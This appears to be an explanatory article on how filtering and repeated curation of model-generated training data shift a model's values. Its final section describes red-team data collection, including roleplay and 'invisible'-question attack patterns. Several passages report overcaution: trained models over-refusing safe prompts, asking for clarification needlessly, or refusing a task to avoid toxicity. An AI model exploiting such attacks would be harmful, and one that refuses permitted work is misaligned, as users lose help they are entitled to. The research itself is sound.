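# How filtering model-generated training scenarios shapes the values a model learns

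## How training scenarios are generated and filtered

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. This phase, called pretraining, gives it knowledge and fluency but does little to make its behavior consistent. Developers then shape its behavior in post-training, using examples of the kinds of conversations and tasks it will handle. Each example contains a scenario (the situation or prompt the model receives) and usually a response (the text or action a model produces for it). A scenario might be a question about a tax form or a user's instruction that conflicts with a company rule.

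People once wrote most training scenarios. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how language models now write new prompts from seed examples, answer them, judge the answers and filter the results. A model that writes candidate scenarios is called a generator. Some candidates are unrealistic, repetitive or badly answered, so a curator (a person, a model or a fixed rule) selects which ones stay in the training set.

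Filtering determines which situations the model practises on during training. It may also affect the model's expressed values, meaning the positions and priorities it shows when answering value-laden questions. Researchers measure these expressed values, which is separate from establishing whether anything deeper lies behind them.

### Training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate a set of example responses, often written by another model, called the teacher. Lambert explains that developers normally mask the scenario during SFT, so the model learns to predict responses but not what users write.

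Preference data consists of scenarios, each with two or more responses and a label for the preferred one. Developers can use this data to train a preference model, also called a reward model, which gives each response a score r. In the standard version, the probability that response A is preferred to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which depends only on the difference between their scores. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Other methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a preference model.

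In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the preference labels instead of a person. The term comes from Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, which guides the labelling with a written list of principles. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more and a model's label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that a model's labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased, meaning that their errors are more systematic.

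Models already produce training labels for questions of personal ethics. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng et al., 2026) trained models on descriptions of interpersonal conflicts. A frozen copy of the model lists the people the user's behaviour affects, then simulates whether each would accept or veto each candidate response. A response that everyone accepts ranks above one that anyone vetoes. The model then trains directly on these comparisons, without a separate preference model. After training, endorsement of users who stated an intention to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%.

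### One pipeline, step by step

A team at Google DeepMind wanted to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits. It described the traits in a short bulleted list and used a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as both generator and teacher to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data.

1. The team split the traits document into pieces, for instance one per trait.
2. For each piece, Pro wrote a scenario in which the trait ought to direct behaviour, and turned it into a user's prompt.
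3. A critique stage checked that the scenario was realistic and would naturally bring out the trait. It helped to have a model answer the prompt first without any special instructions. If that answer was full of platitudes, the prompt might need changing to force engagement with the details.
4. Pro answered the prompt with the trait in its system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation. The instructions told it to embody the trait without exaggeration and without mentioning the document.
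5. In a separate conversation, Pro revised the answer to fit the trait more closely while keeping it natural.
6. An autorater, a model that grades text against set criteria, dropped unrealistic or otherwise weak responses. A deduplication stage then removed prompts whose embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) were too similar.

The team deleted the system prompts and trained Flash on the remaining pairs, mixed with ordinary SFT data. This led to mild to significant improvements on four safety evaluations that were deliberately different from the training scenarios. In one, a simulated therapy client tried to get the model to validate delusions. In another, the model faced a direct threat to its autonomy while handling emails. The team reported these gains for the whole recipe and did not isolate the last filter's contribution.

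It also tested a version that used preference data. For each prompt, Pro wrote a second response from instructions that omitted the trait, and the critique stage made sure that this "rejected" response did not show the trait. The results were sometimes marginally better than with SFT.

According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), related work usually breaks a single specification into explicit facts or values, then generates many documents that each reinforce a few of them. Removing duplicates and filtering for quality are also standard advice.

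### Where selection happens

A generator writes some kinds of scenario more often than others, so selection begins before any filter runs. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 20,000 stories from the prompt "write a story" and half of them contained a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) recounts that Hamilton and Mimno traced the habit to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) notes that such habits pass from teacher model to student model and can grow along the way, which matters most when developers repeat the process over several generations of models.

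Repeated lighthouses in a model's output are harmless, but the same narrowness does more harm in safety training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that synthetic data is most useful there for rare and difficult cases, such as escalating disclosures or requests with several intentions. Ordinary sampling seldom produces these cases.

Generators also refuse some requests, which reduces the yield and can skew the remaining data toward the groups and expressions that get past a model's safety training. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had this problem when generating hate speech to train detectors. One way to avoid it is to use a model without that training. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Claude to write synthetic conversations on sensitive topics for *Clio* (2024), its system for studying how people use Claude, though it used the conversations to test the system,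 not to train a model.

A curator may next filter the scenarios themselves, most often for realism, which can remove more of some kinds than others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had people rate model-written evaluation scenarios and found only moderate plausibility overall, because some were adversarial probes such as jailbreak attempts and social engineering. The paper keeps these probes and calls them essential. A training pipeline with a strict realism threshold would probably lose more of them than of everyday requests.

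Difficulty is another criterion. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains agents that search the web, ran each query four times and kept only queries with at least one success and one failure. Selection can also counter the generator's tendency to repeat the same kinds of scenario. For each new scenario, *PrivacyAlign* (2026) generates four candidates and keeps the one whose attributes are rarest in the data so far.

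Filters on responses are applied later and can remove many records. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a judge model reviewed 4,413 records of agents carrying out tasks and kept 2,871, or 65%. It marked 895 for an incorrect or incomplete result, 431 because the agent had not genuinely used the skill in question, 385 as unnatural and 129 for touching protected files; some records failed for more than one reason. A second judge agreed with 91 of 100 sampled decisions, and the retained records span several application areas. The retained set could still be skewed, because the two judges may share a bias and the filter may keep far more records from one area than from another.

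Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, filter preference data by keeping the roughly 30% of comparisons on which separate criteria agree most. Deduplication is also a filter. It removes the most examples from crowded regions of the data, so it tends to reduce the share of whatever the generator writes most often.

### The arithmetic of selection

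Let p(x) be the share of scenarios of kind x among the candidates, and let s(x) be the keep rate, the share of candidates of that kind that the curator retains. The share of kind x in the training set is then

q(x) = p(x)s(x) / Σ p(x′)s(x′),

where the sum runs over all kinds of scenario. In short, q(x) is proportional to p(x)s(x).

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 scenarios, and in 3,000 of them a user's wishes conflict with a rule. A judge rates many of these conflicts as contrived and passes only 20% of the scenarios that contain them, compared with 60% of the other 7,000.

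| Kind of scenario | Candidates | Share before | Keep rate | Kept | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User conflicts with a rule | 3,000 | 30% | 20% | 600 | 12.5% |
| Other | 7,000 | 70% | 60% | 4,200 | 87.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | 48% | 4,800 | 100% |

The drop in conflicts from 30% of the candidates to 12.5% of the training set is a selection effect, a difference between kept data and candidate data that comes from how the curator chose. Nobody chose the 12.5% share. The drop comes entirely from the ratio between the judge's keep rates for the two kinds of scenario. If the judge had passed 10% of conflicts and 30% of the rest, the training set would be half the size with the same mix. The shift therefore can't be inferred from the overall keep rate. A judge that passed 48% of both kinds would also leave 4,800 scenarios, but 30% of them would be conflicts.

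Small differences in how often filters keep conflict scenarios also compound, even if no single filter looks badly biased. If each of three successive filters keeps conflict scenarios at 70% of the rate for other scenarios, the combined ratio is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a third, and a conflict share that starts at 30% ends near 13%.

Whether a change in the mix of scenarios is a problem depends on the developer's target. If the developer wanted conflicts to make up 10% of the training set, this filter brings the mix closer to that target. Distributional skew is a departure from a stated target mix.

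When the keep rate for a kind of scenario is zero or close to it, the filter leaves a coverage gap, meaning that kind is absent or nearly absent from the training set. Giving more weight to the 600 conflicts that passed the filter could restore their old share, but reweighting can't restore a kind of scenario if none passed. Gaps can also arise without a filter, when the generator never writes a kind of scenario.

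Filtering can also create correlations that the candidates did not have. Suppose 1,000 candidates come from polite users and 1,000 from rude ones, and half the requests in each group are harmful, so politeness gives no information about harm. A curator then discards half of the polite harmful requests because they seem implausible. Now two thirds of the polite requests (500 of 750) are harmless, compared with half of the rude ones. A model trained on this set can learn that courtesy is a reason to comply, even though no individual example teaches that.

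Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) derived the general case in *Competency Problems*. Suppose a feature and a label are unrelated and balanced, and a curator rejects examples that combine the feature with one label with probability r. The other label's frequency among examples with that feature then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), which gives the two thirds above when r = 0.5. Collecting more data through the same filter does not help, because the estimate converges on the wrong value. They were considering human biases, but the algebra holds for any curator that rejects examples in this way.

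They also found that models learn such correlations. They gave single words, without context, to a model trained on a data set about whether one sentence follows from another. The model assigned 8 to 15 percentage points more probability to a class when the word correlated strongly with that class in the data than when it did not. On a second data set, the difference was only 2 points.

### Why the effect on values is not automatic

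None of this proves that the trained model will behave differently. SFT teaches a model how to respond given a scenario, and a filter on scenarios alone leaves the response to each surviving scenario as it was. Write T(y|x) for the probability that the teacher gives response y to scenario x, and π(y|x) for the trained model's probability. Apart from a constant, the average training loss is

Σ q(x) · KL(T(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)),

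where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they agree. A model that matches the teacher on every scenario brings every term to zero, and it does so whether conflicts carry a weight of 30% or 12.5%. If the model learned the right response to every scenario exactly, filtering scenarios would change nothing wherever some data remained.

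*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) shows that the effect of filtering on a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs, depends on how the classifier learns. When selection depends only on the input and every input has some chance of being kept, a learner that models the label given the input reaches the same answer with unlimited data as it would without filtering, but other learners do not. A test on a public data set made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people. For logistic regression, the harm from this bias shrank as the sample grew. For a soft-margin support vector machine, which trades errors in one region against errors in another, the harm persisted. The error rate of naive Bayes, which falsely assumes that input features are independent given the label, rose as the biased sample grew.

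Language models fall short of the ideal learner in several ways, most obviously because they learn from limited data. The filtered set has 600 conflict scenarios, whereas a random 4,800 of the original candidates would have included about 1,440. What the model learns about conflicts therefore depends more on the chance details of those 600.

The effect of filtering also depends on the model's capacity. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews the standard result that a shifted mix of inputs does no lasting harm if the model can represent the true function. Otherwise, the best available fit depends on the mix. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes an over-constrained model as one that may fit the data well only in some regions. A hypothetical model might be so crude that it can learn only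 one number, how often to side with the rule over the user. If siding with the rule is right in every conflict scenario and wrong in all others, that number is 30% on the unfiltered data and 12.5% on the filtered data. Large language models are far less crude, but a short round of fine-tuning does not let them fit every case separately. How far the classifier results carry over to them is an empirical question.

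The last route is generalization to cases missing from the data, which has caused failures in real pipelines. Google DeepMind tried to teach "appropriate agency" with scenarios in which the user's question was underspecified and the model asked for clarification. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the set had too few questions that needed no clarification, so always asking fitted the data as well as asking only when appropriate. The team's explanation is that too much data of the form "if X then Y" teaches the model to "always do Y".

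A gap in the training data can also look like a change in values. The same synthetic data contained no tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software, and the model sometimes became worse at using tools. In one safety evaluation, this looked like a refusal to act, because a model that cannot use a tool may invent a reason for not using it. Both gaps arose because the pipeline never generated the missing examples, but a filter that removed such examples would leave the same gaps. Mixing in ordinary supervised fine-tuning data helped a lot.

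López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind in *Safety for Whom?*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation, using only harmful scenarios. In one configuration, refusals of such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, also rose from 2% to 74%. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts. Wrongful refusals on new harmless counterparts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the matching harmful prompts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. The added examples also used a different training objective, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so the mix of scenarios was not the only change.

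### What a filter on responses does

Filtering responses changes what a model learns. Suppose a teacher model answers a certain dilemma firmly half the time and evasively the other half, and a judge accepts 80% of the firm answers and 20% of the evasive ones. Firm answers then make up 80% of the filtered data. A perfect learner with unlimited data will match that proportion and answer firmly 80% of the time.

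López-Ávila and colleagues started with some 5,000 harmless prompts and responses from an outside model. They kept nearly all the prompts but replaced the responses with the target model's own, using only those that passed a guard model's check. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. The source of the responses and the filter on them changed together, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

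Google DeepMind changed only which examples it removed from the training data. Removing every example whose response opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise reduced the share of such openings in the retrained model's responses from 52% to 41%. Removing examples whose responses opened with emotional validation reduced those openings from 26% to 20%. The model's tendency to confirm delusions stayed about the same in both runs. Removing an example also removes its scenario, so these runs did not filter responses alone. The modest effects fit the finding in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly.

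Filtering responses also indirectly filters scenarios, because a scenario is dropped if none of its responses passes. If each response passes with probability a, and the developer generates k responses per scenario, the scenario survives with probability 1 − (1 − a)^k. With one response, an easy scenario (a = 0.9) is 4.5 times as likely to survive as a hard one (a = 0.2). With four responses, the easy scenario is almost certain to survive and the hard one has a 59% chance.

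*DART-Math* (2024) examined a synthetic mathematics dataset that kept only correct solutions and found that more than half of the hardest questions were missing, although those had been the most numerous in the original. Nearly all the questions were solvable, since models given enough attempts found a correct answer to over 99% of a test sample. Preference data has a similar problem, because a scenario provides no comparison to learn from if every response passes or every response fails.

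For the political refusal data, López-Ávila and colleagues first gave the model one attempt at each harmful prompt. It produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 prompts (19.88%), so filtering removed them, though these may well have been the prompts on which the model most needed training. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions to refuse cut the loss to 79 prompts (0.20%). Another repair, which required less computation, kept each failed prompt by pairing it with a generic refusal that had been accepted for a different prompt. López-Ávila and colleagues do not claim that either repair trains a better model than the other.

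## What repeated curation does to a model

Some developers filter model-generated training data over several rounds. A model trained on the filtered data generates the next candidates, so the same filter acts on a mix it has already shifted. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-run effect of this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

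The motivating example was image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt and has the user pick one to enlarge. The public data set JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so any model trained on it learns from what users picked.

### The loop, step by step

1. The current model generates K candidates independently.
2. A curator picks one. Each candidate x has a reward r(x), a number for how much the curator likes it. The chance of picking x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K candidates.
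3. After many such picks, developers train the next model on the picks alone.

For K = 2, step 2 is the formula that preference models use to compare two responses.

If the next model learns the mix of picks exactly, then as K grows its probability of generating x approaches

p_new(x) = p_old(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r],

where E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the old model's output. This is the one-round selection formula with e^r(x) in place of the keep rate. After t rounds, the probability of x is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x)), where p_0 is the initial model.

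The same expression appears in preference training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to β times the KL divergence from that model. The optimal distribution is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(r(x)/β), which matches the result of t rounds of curation when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking therefore have the same effect as preference training with β = 1/10, although nobody has written down a reward and the new model never trains on the rejected candidates.

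If a generator writes two kinds of scenario equally often and the curator gives one kind twice the weight e^r of the other, the curator will pick the higher-weighted kind two times in three when choosing between one of each. With large K, the odds in favor of that kind double every round, from 1 to 1 at the start to 32 to 1 after five rounds.

| Round | Favored kind, large K | Favored kind, K = 2 | Favored kind, large K, half the data from the original mix |
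|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 66.4% | 61.8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 73.9% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 80.3% | 63.7% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 85.6% | 63.9% |

With only two candidates, the curator often has two of the same kind to choose from, so the model shifts more slowly than it would with more candidates. With K candidates, a single round can multiply the probability of any output by at most K.

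Ferbach and colleagues also proved how fast the reward rises. In each round, the average of e^r grows by at least

(K − 1)/K · Var[e^r] / e^r*,

where Var is the variance over the current model's output and r* is the highest reward that the initial model can reach. Curation therefore moves a model fastest while its outputs differ a lot in how much the curator likes them. In the large-K column above, the favored kind gains 17 percentage points in the first round and 3 in the fifth. In the long run the variance falls to zero, and the model generates only outputs with the top reward. Outputs that tie for the top keep their original proportions relative to one another, so variety survives only where the curator is indifferent to it.

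Reference data, meaning real examples or samples from the initial model, limits the drift. If developers mix some into every round, the average of e^r still ends up higher than at the start. The proof also bounds how far the model can move from the reference data if curated picks make up less than 1/K of the training set, or less than a quarter with four candidates per pick. The curated share in the last column of the table is too large for the bound to apply, but the favored kind still levels off at 64% instead of 100%.

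### Tests on images

Ferbach and colleagues first tested the loop on toy data, training a diffusion model on points from eight Gaussian clusters, with a reward for points near the center of one cluster. When the model trained only on the selected samples, it collapsed onto that cluster. When reference data made up half of each training set, the model stayed stable and placed more points near the favored center.

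The next experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round the model generated 50,000 images and the curation step kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model moved toward generating only airplanes over ten rounds.

A second reward, closer to an ordinary quality filter, was the classifier's confidence in its top answer, whatever that answer was. This reward didn't explicitly favor any class, but the class proportions still became increasingly uneven because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others. A judge that scores scenarios for realism could have the same effect on topics if it recognizes realism more easily in some topics than in others. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the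 average reward still rose before leveling off.

### What must hold for scenarios and values

The theory applies to any kind of output, including text. Whether it describes a given training pipeline depends on several conditions.

The most important condition for compounding is that the filtered scenarios affect how the next ones are generated. Ordinary SFT does not train a model to write scenarios, so the effect of filtering them does not compound through SFT alone. It compounds if developers train the next generator on the scenarios that passed, or give it those scenarios as seed examples. If a team returns to an unchanged generator each round, the skew stays the same as after one round. The effect of filtering responses compounds more easily, because a model that trains on its own filtered responses learns to produce more like them.

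For small preferences to add up, the curator must also favor the same kinds of scenario from round to round, because random errors tend to cancel out. If two equally common kinds of scenario differ in reward by only 0.1, one round of large-K curation raises the favored kind from 50% to 52.5% of the mix, which a spot check could easily miss, and ten rounds raise it to 73%.

The proofs about curation assume that the new model perfectly reproduces the mix it trains on, but real language models reproduce it imperfectly.

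Finally, the shifted mix of scenarios would have to change the model's expressed values, and it might not. The loop experiments described here measured image classes, colors, news topics and task scores, but not expressed values.

### Preferences that change with the model

People's tastes may shift as they see more of a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added this to the theory. They represent the curator's preferences as a set of weights on features of the output, such as topic or style. After each round, the weights move a fraction β of the way toward the average features of the new model's output. (This β is a speed of adaptation and has nothing to do with the regularization strength above.)

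If the curator's preferences are fixed, the output with the highest reward takes over, however rare it was at first, as long as the initial model could generate it. If the preferences change and there is no reference data, any output can take over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the curator's preferences. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". With enough reference data, there is only one end point, and it doesn't depend on the starting preferences.

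In the main test, on CIFAR-10, the curator initially preferred airplanes, and the model trained only on curated images. The share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the curator initially preferred cats, the model moved toward cats instead. When real images made up 90% of the training data, the classes stayed close to even with either initial preference. When the data was half real and half curated, airplanes leveled off at around half of the output.

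These runs are better evidence about curation than about changing preferences. The adaptation speed was 0.01, so the initial preferences still carried 82% of their weight after 20 rounds. In a run with a speed of 0.3, the preferences followed the model's output and at first became more even, which slowed the model's concentration on airplanes. As airplanes became more common in the output, the preferences shifted back toward them.

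The proof also guarantees a single end point over a much narrower range of curated proportions than the experiments suggest. At the sharpness of choice used in the tests, it requires fewer than one example in ten billion to be curated. Wei and colleagues call their range conservative because it relies on worst-case constants. The evidence that a model remains stable with 10% curated data therefore comes from the experiments.

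The test closest to a set of training scenarios ran the same loop on text. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, generated 5,000 news texts per round, and the curation step kept 2,500. When the loop started with a preference for sports, sports stories made up more than 90% of the output by the tenth round. When it started with a preference for science and technology, those stories took over in the same way.

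However, GPT-2 did not reproduce its training mix well. Even when all the training data came from a balanced reference set, the topics it generated were uneven and fluctuated from round to round. A language model can therefore skew the mix without curation.

Reference data can keep a model's output balanced without being balanced itself. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four image classes to keep at least 8% of the output, even though the curator favored airplanes. When balanced reference data made up half of the training set, all four classes ended up below 8%. When the reference data came almost entirely from those four classes, about a third of the training set was enough to keep each class between 8.4% and 11.3%. The method fell short on text, where world news reached 14% against a target of 15%, even though 90% of the training data was reference data and the design had allowed for GPT-2's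 errors.

### Models that train on each other's output

Web data and shared data sets contain the output of many models, each with its own users. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on a mixture of real data, their own curated output and the other's. More curation always brings a single model closer to its curator's preferences, but when two models train on each other's output, it can move a model further from them.

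One experiment used two image generators with conflicting curators, one preferring warm colors and the other cool colors. Half of each model's training data was real and half was curated. Adding 2,000 curated images to the warm model's 8,000 training images raised the curated share from 50% to 60%. When no more than 30% of the warm model's synthetic data came from the cool model, the extra curation made its images warmer, as intended. With a larger share from the cool model, the same addition made its images less warm.

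The most direct explanation is that some of the added images reflect the other curator's taste, so a larger curated share brings in more of the conflicting preference. Less obviously, even if the added data pushes the first model in the right direction, the second model changes in response, and its output feeds back into the first. Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that this feedback can outweigh the original push.

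They also tested two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. One summarized long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, but each trained only on data from the other, with no real data. Each model's scores on its own task hardly changed, while its scores on the other model's kind of input improved. The summarizer, for instance, improved on short texts but not on the long articles it was meant for. The setup was extreme, but the result is a reason to test a model on scenarios unlike those in the loop before concluding that its behavior has changed in general.

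The practical risk for developers comes from combining data sets. A team may know how it filtered its own scenarios but still import another team's preferences along with that team's data.

### Where a model curator's preferences come from

When a model selects the training scenarios, its preferences replace human ones. The curator is often a preference model, which developers usually build on an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the choice of language model affects which values the preference model favors.

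One study examined ten leading preference models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every word in its vocabulary. They then used word lists from psychology to compare two groups of values, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement, with words like "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "family".

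Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just familiar words. The differences were of medium size, and even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words (3.67 versus 2.33 on average). Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words in their top ten.

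After pretraining, the original Llama and Gemma models already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words. To rule out differences in later training, Christian and colleagues trained their own preference models on both, using identical preference data and settings. The gap was widest at the start. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted.

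Most of the difference between Llama- and Gemma-based preference models disappeared with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. But preference models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. An outside pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

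Single words are a narrow test, and Christian and colleagues did not use these preference models to filter anything. Still, their results make it more plausible that the condition of a consistent bias holds. A curator's bias that comes from pretraining will point the same way in every round, and it may remain if a developer replaces the preference data but keeps the same base model.

A model's preferences also depend on whose responses it trained on. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, fine-tuned models on each other's responses to about 52,000 everyday prompts and then used them as judges. After training on responses from LLaMa2-7B, the larger model Mixtral-8x7B chose answers from LLaMa2-based models 4.4 percentage points more often. Its agreement with human judges fell by 9.9 points, to 57.4%. The base model still influenced preferences more than the new data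 did. This is some evidence that when a model acts as curator, its preferences can drift toward the output it trains on, as Wei and colleagues assume for people.

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes having a model filter its own pretraining data according to a constitution, training a new model on what remains, and repeating this until the model approves of everything it was trained on. The process must end because each round can only remove documents. If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, a fraction (1 − p)^n of the original harmful documents is left after n rounds.

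Mistakes also compound, so a filter that wrongly drops 5% of some useful kind of document each round will have dropped about 40% of it after ten rounds. Young also warns that successive models may read the same constitution differently, so the standard can drift even if its wording stays the same. The end point guarantees only that the model and its data are consistent with each other, and both could still differ from human values. The proposal is theoretical, and Young did not test it.

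### Selecting for a trait on purpose

Developers can also use selection deliberately, which Shimabucoro and colleagues call "active inheritance". They kept the prompts fixed, generated several responses to each and trained only on the response that scored best on a chosen measure, so the filter removed responses but no scenarios. They ran one round and did not feed the trained model's output back in.

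The study's comparison group trained on a response picked at random from the same candidates, so the difference between the two groups comes from the selection rather than from training on synthetic data as such. The table shows the results when LLaMa2-7B wrote all ten candidates for each prompt.

| Aim of selection | Trained model | Before training | Random pick | Best-scoring pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
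| Longer responses (tokens) | LLaMa2-7B | 196 | 184 | 211 |
| Longer responses (tokens) | Mixtral-8x7B | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| More varied vocabulary (score) | LLaMa2-7B | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| More varied vocabulary (score) | Mixtral-8x7B | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Lower toxicity (worst-case score) | LLaMa2-7B | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Lower toxicity (worst-case score) | Mixtral-8x7B | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |

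Selection had the clearest effect on toxicity. Training on random picks changed toxicity little or made it worse, while training on the least toxic picks lowered it by more than 20 points from the starting level. Comparing response length before and after training would overstate the effect of selection. Mixtral's responses more than doubled in length, growing by 165 tokens after training on the longest picks, but they also grew by 142 tokens after training on random picks. When the candidates came from five different models, LLaMa2-7B's responses were longer after training on random picks (344 tokens) than after training on the longest ones (326).

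The theory of repeated curation predicts that selection gets stronger when each pick is made from more candidates. When the team went from 5 to 10 to 25 candidates per prompt, selection for vocabulary did get stronger, but the gains in length were smaller with the larger pools.

Selecting for one trait can change others. Shimabucoro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not monitor such side effects, but one of their examples suggests that refusing tasks might be one. Given the opening of an angry political rant to continue, the model trained for low toxicity replied that it could not provide profanity or insults. This reply scored well on the toxicity measure, although the model had refused the task instead of writing a milder continuation.

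## Red-team prompts and Constitutional AI

Red teaming is the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Developers use these prompts to test models and as scenarios for safety training. In 2022, DeepMind showed that a language model could write red-team prompts, and Anthropic released a large collection written by people. Anthropic then trained an assistant on a mix of human-written and model-written prompts, using a method it called Constitutional AI.

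### Attacks from crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per set of five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, about two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and none reported being under 25.

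Workers chatted with an AI assistant under instructions to "make the AI behave badly". They saw a short list of example topics but could choose others, within their own tolerance for upsetting material. After each message, the assistant offered two responses, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

The workers' picks also served as preference data, since the response a worker passed over was the less harmful one. To train its preference model, Anthropic wanted many comparisons from a single model, so it directed 17,739 of the attacks, nearly half, at one version of the assistant.

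Reviewers later tagged the topics of 1,000 sampled conversations. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behavior such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. Many conversations fitted none of the specific tags.

This mix of topics came from the workers' own choices, not from Anthropic, and about 50 workers wrote some 80% of the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers were paid per conversation, which rewarded speed. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group, which added many near-duplicates.

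The collection also has gaps. The models had trained partly on Python code, but nobody asked for a malicious program, and the instructions did not mention that possibility. Anthropic's staff found that they could get harmful output by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the released data contains no such attacks.

Ganguli and colleagues report that Anthropic filtered out every conversation that matched text patterns for personal information, such as addresses, phone numbers and identity documents. A cluster of 916 attacks tried to extract personal information, so this filter probably removed a larger share of privacy attacks than of other attacks, but Ganguli and colleagues do not report how many conversations it removed. Anthropic released the rest, including failed attacks, in a public repository called HH-RLHF. Other researchers have since audited the repository's preference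 data for the values it favors.

### Attacks from a model

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead of crowdworkers to write attacks on a chatbot. The model was DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, and the chatbot was also built on Gopher. A smaller model, trained on human-labelled conversations, estimated the probability r that the chatbot's reply was offensive.

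The team tried four ways of writing questions, and all but the first used past success to guide the next questions.

1. In the simplest version, Gopher continued a list headed "List of questions to ask someone". It wrote half a million unique questions, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply.
2. The second version added five of those questions to the list as examples. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to e^(r/T), with T = 0.1. A question whose reply was certainly offensive therefore had e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of one whose reply was certainly harmless.
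3. The third version fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.
4. The last version continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded questions for drawing offensive replies. A KL penalty limited how far the model could move from the fine-tuned version.

The exponential weighting in the second version has the same form as the curator's choice in the theory of repeated curation. With five examples taken from a large pool, the new questions drew more offensive replies than the originals and were about as varied. Fine-tuning produced questions that drew a similar number of offensive replies but were less varied.

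Reinforcement learning showed the trade-off most clearly. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, about eleven times the original rate. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the model had discovered that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as effective and varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier data set. (The measure of variety was how much each question's wording overlapped with others from the same method.)

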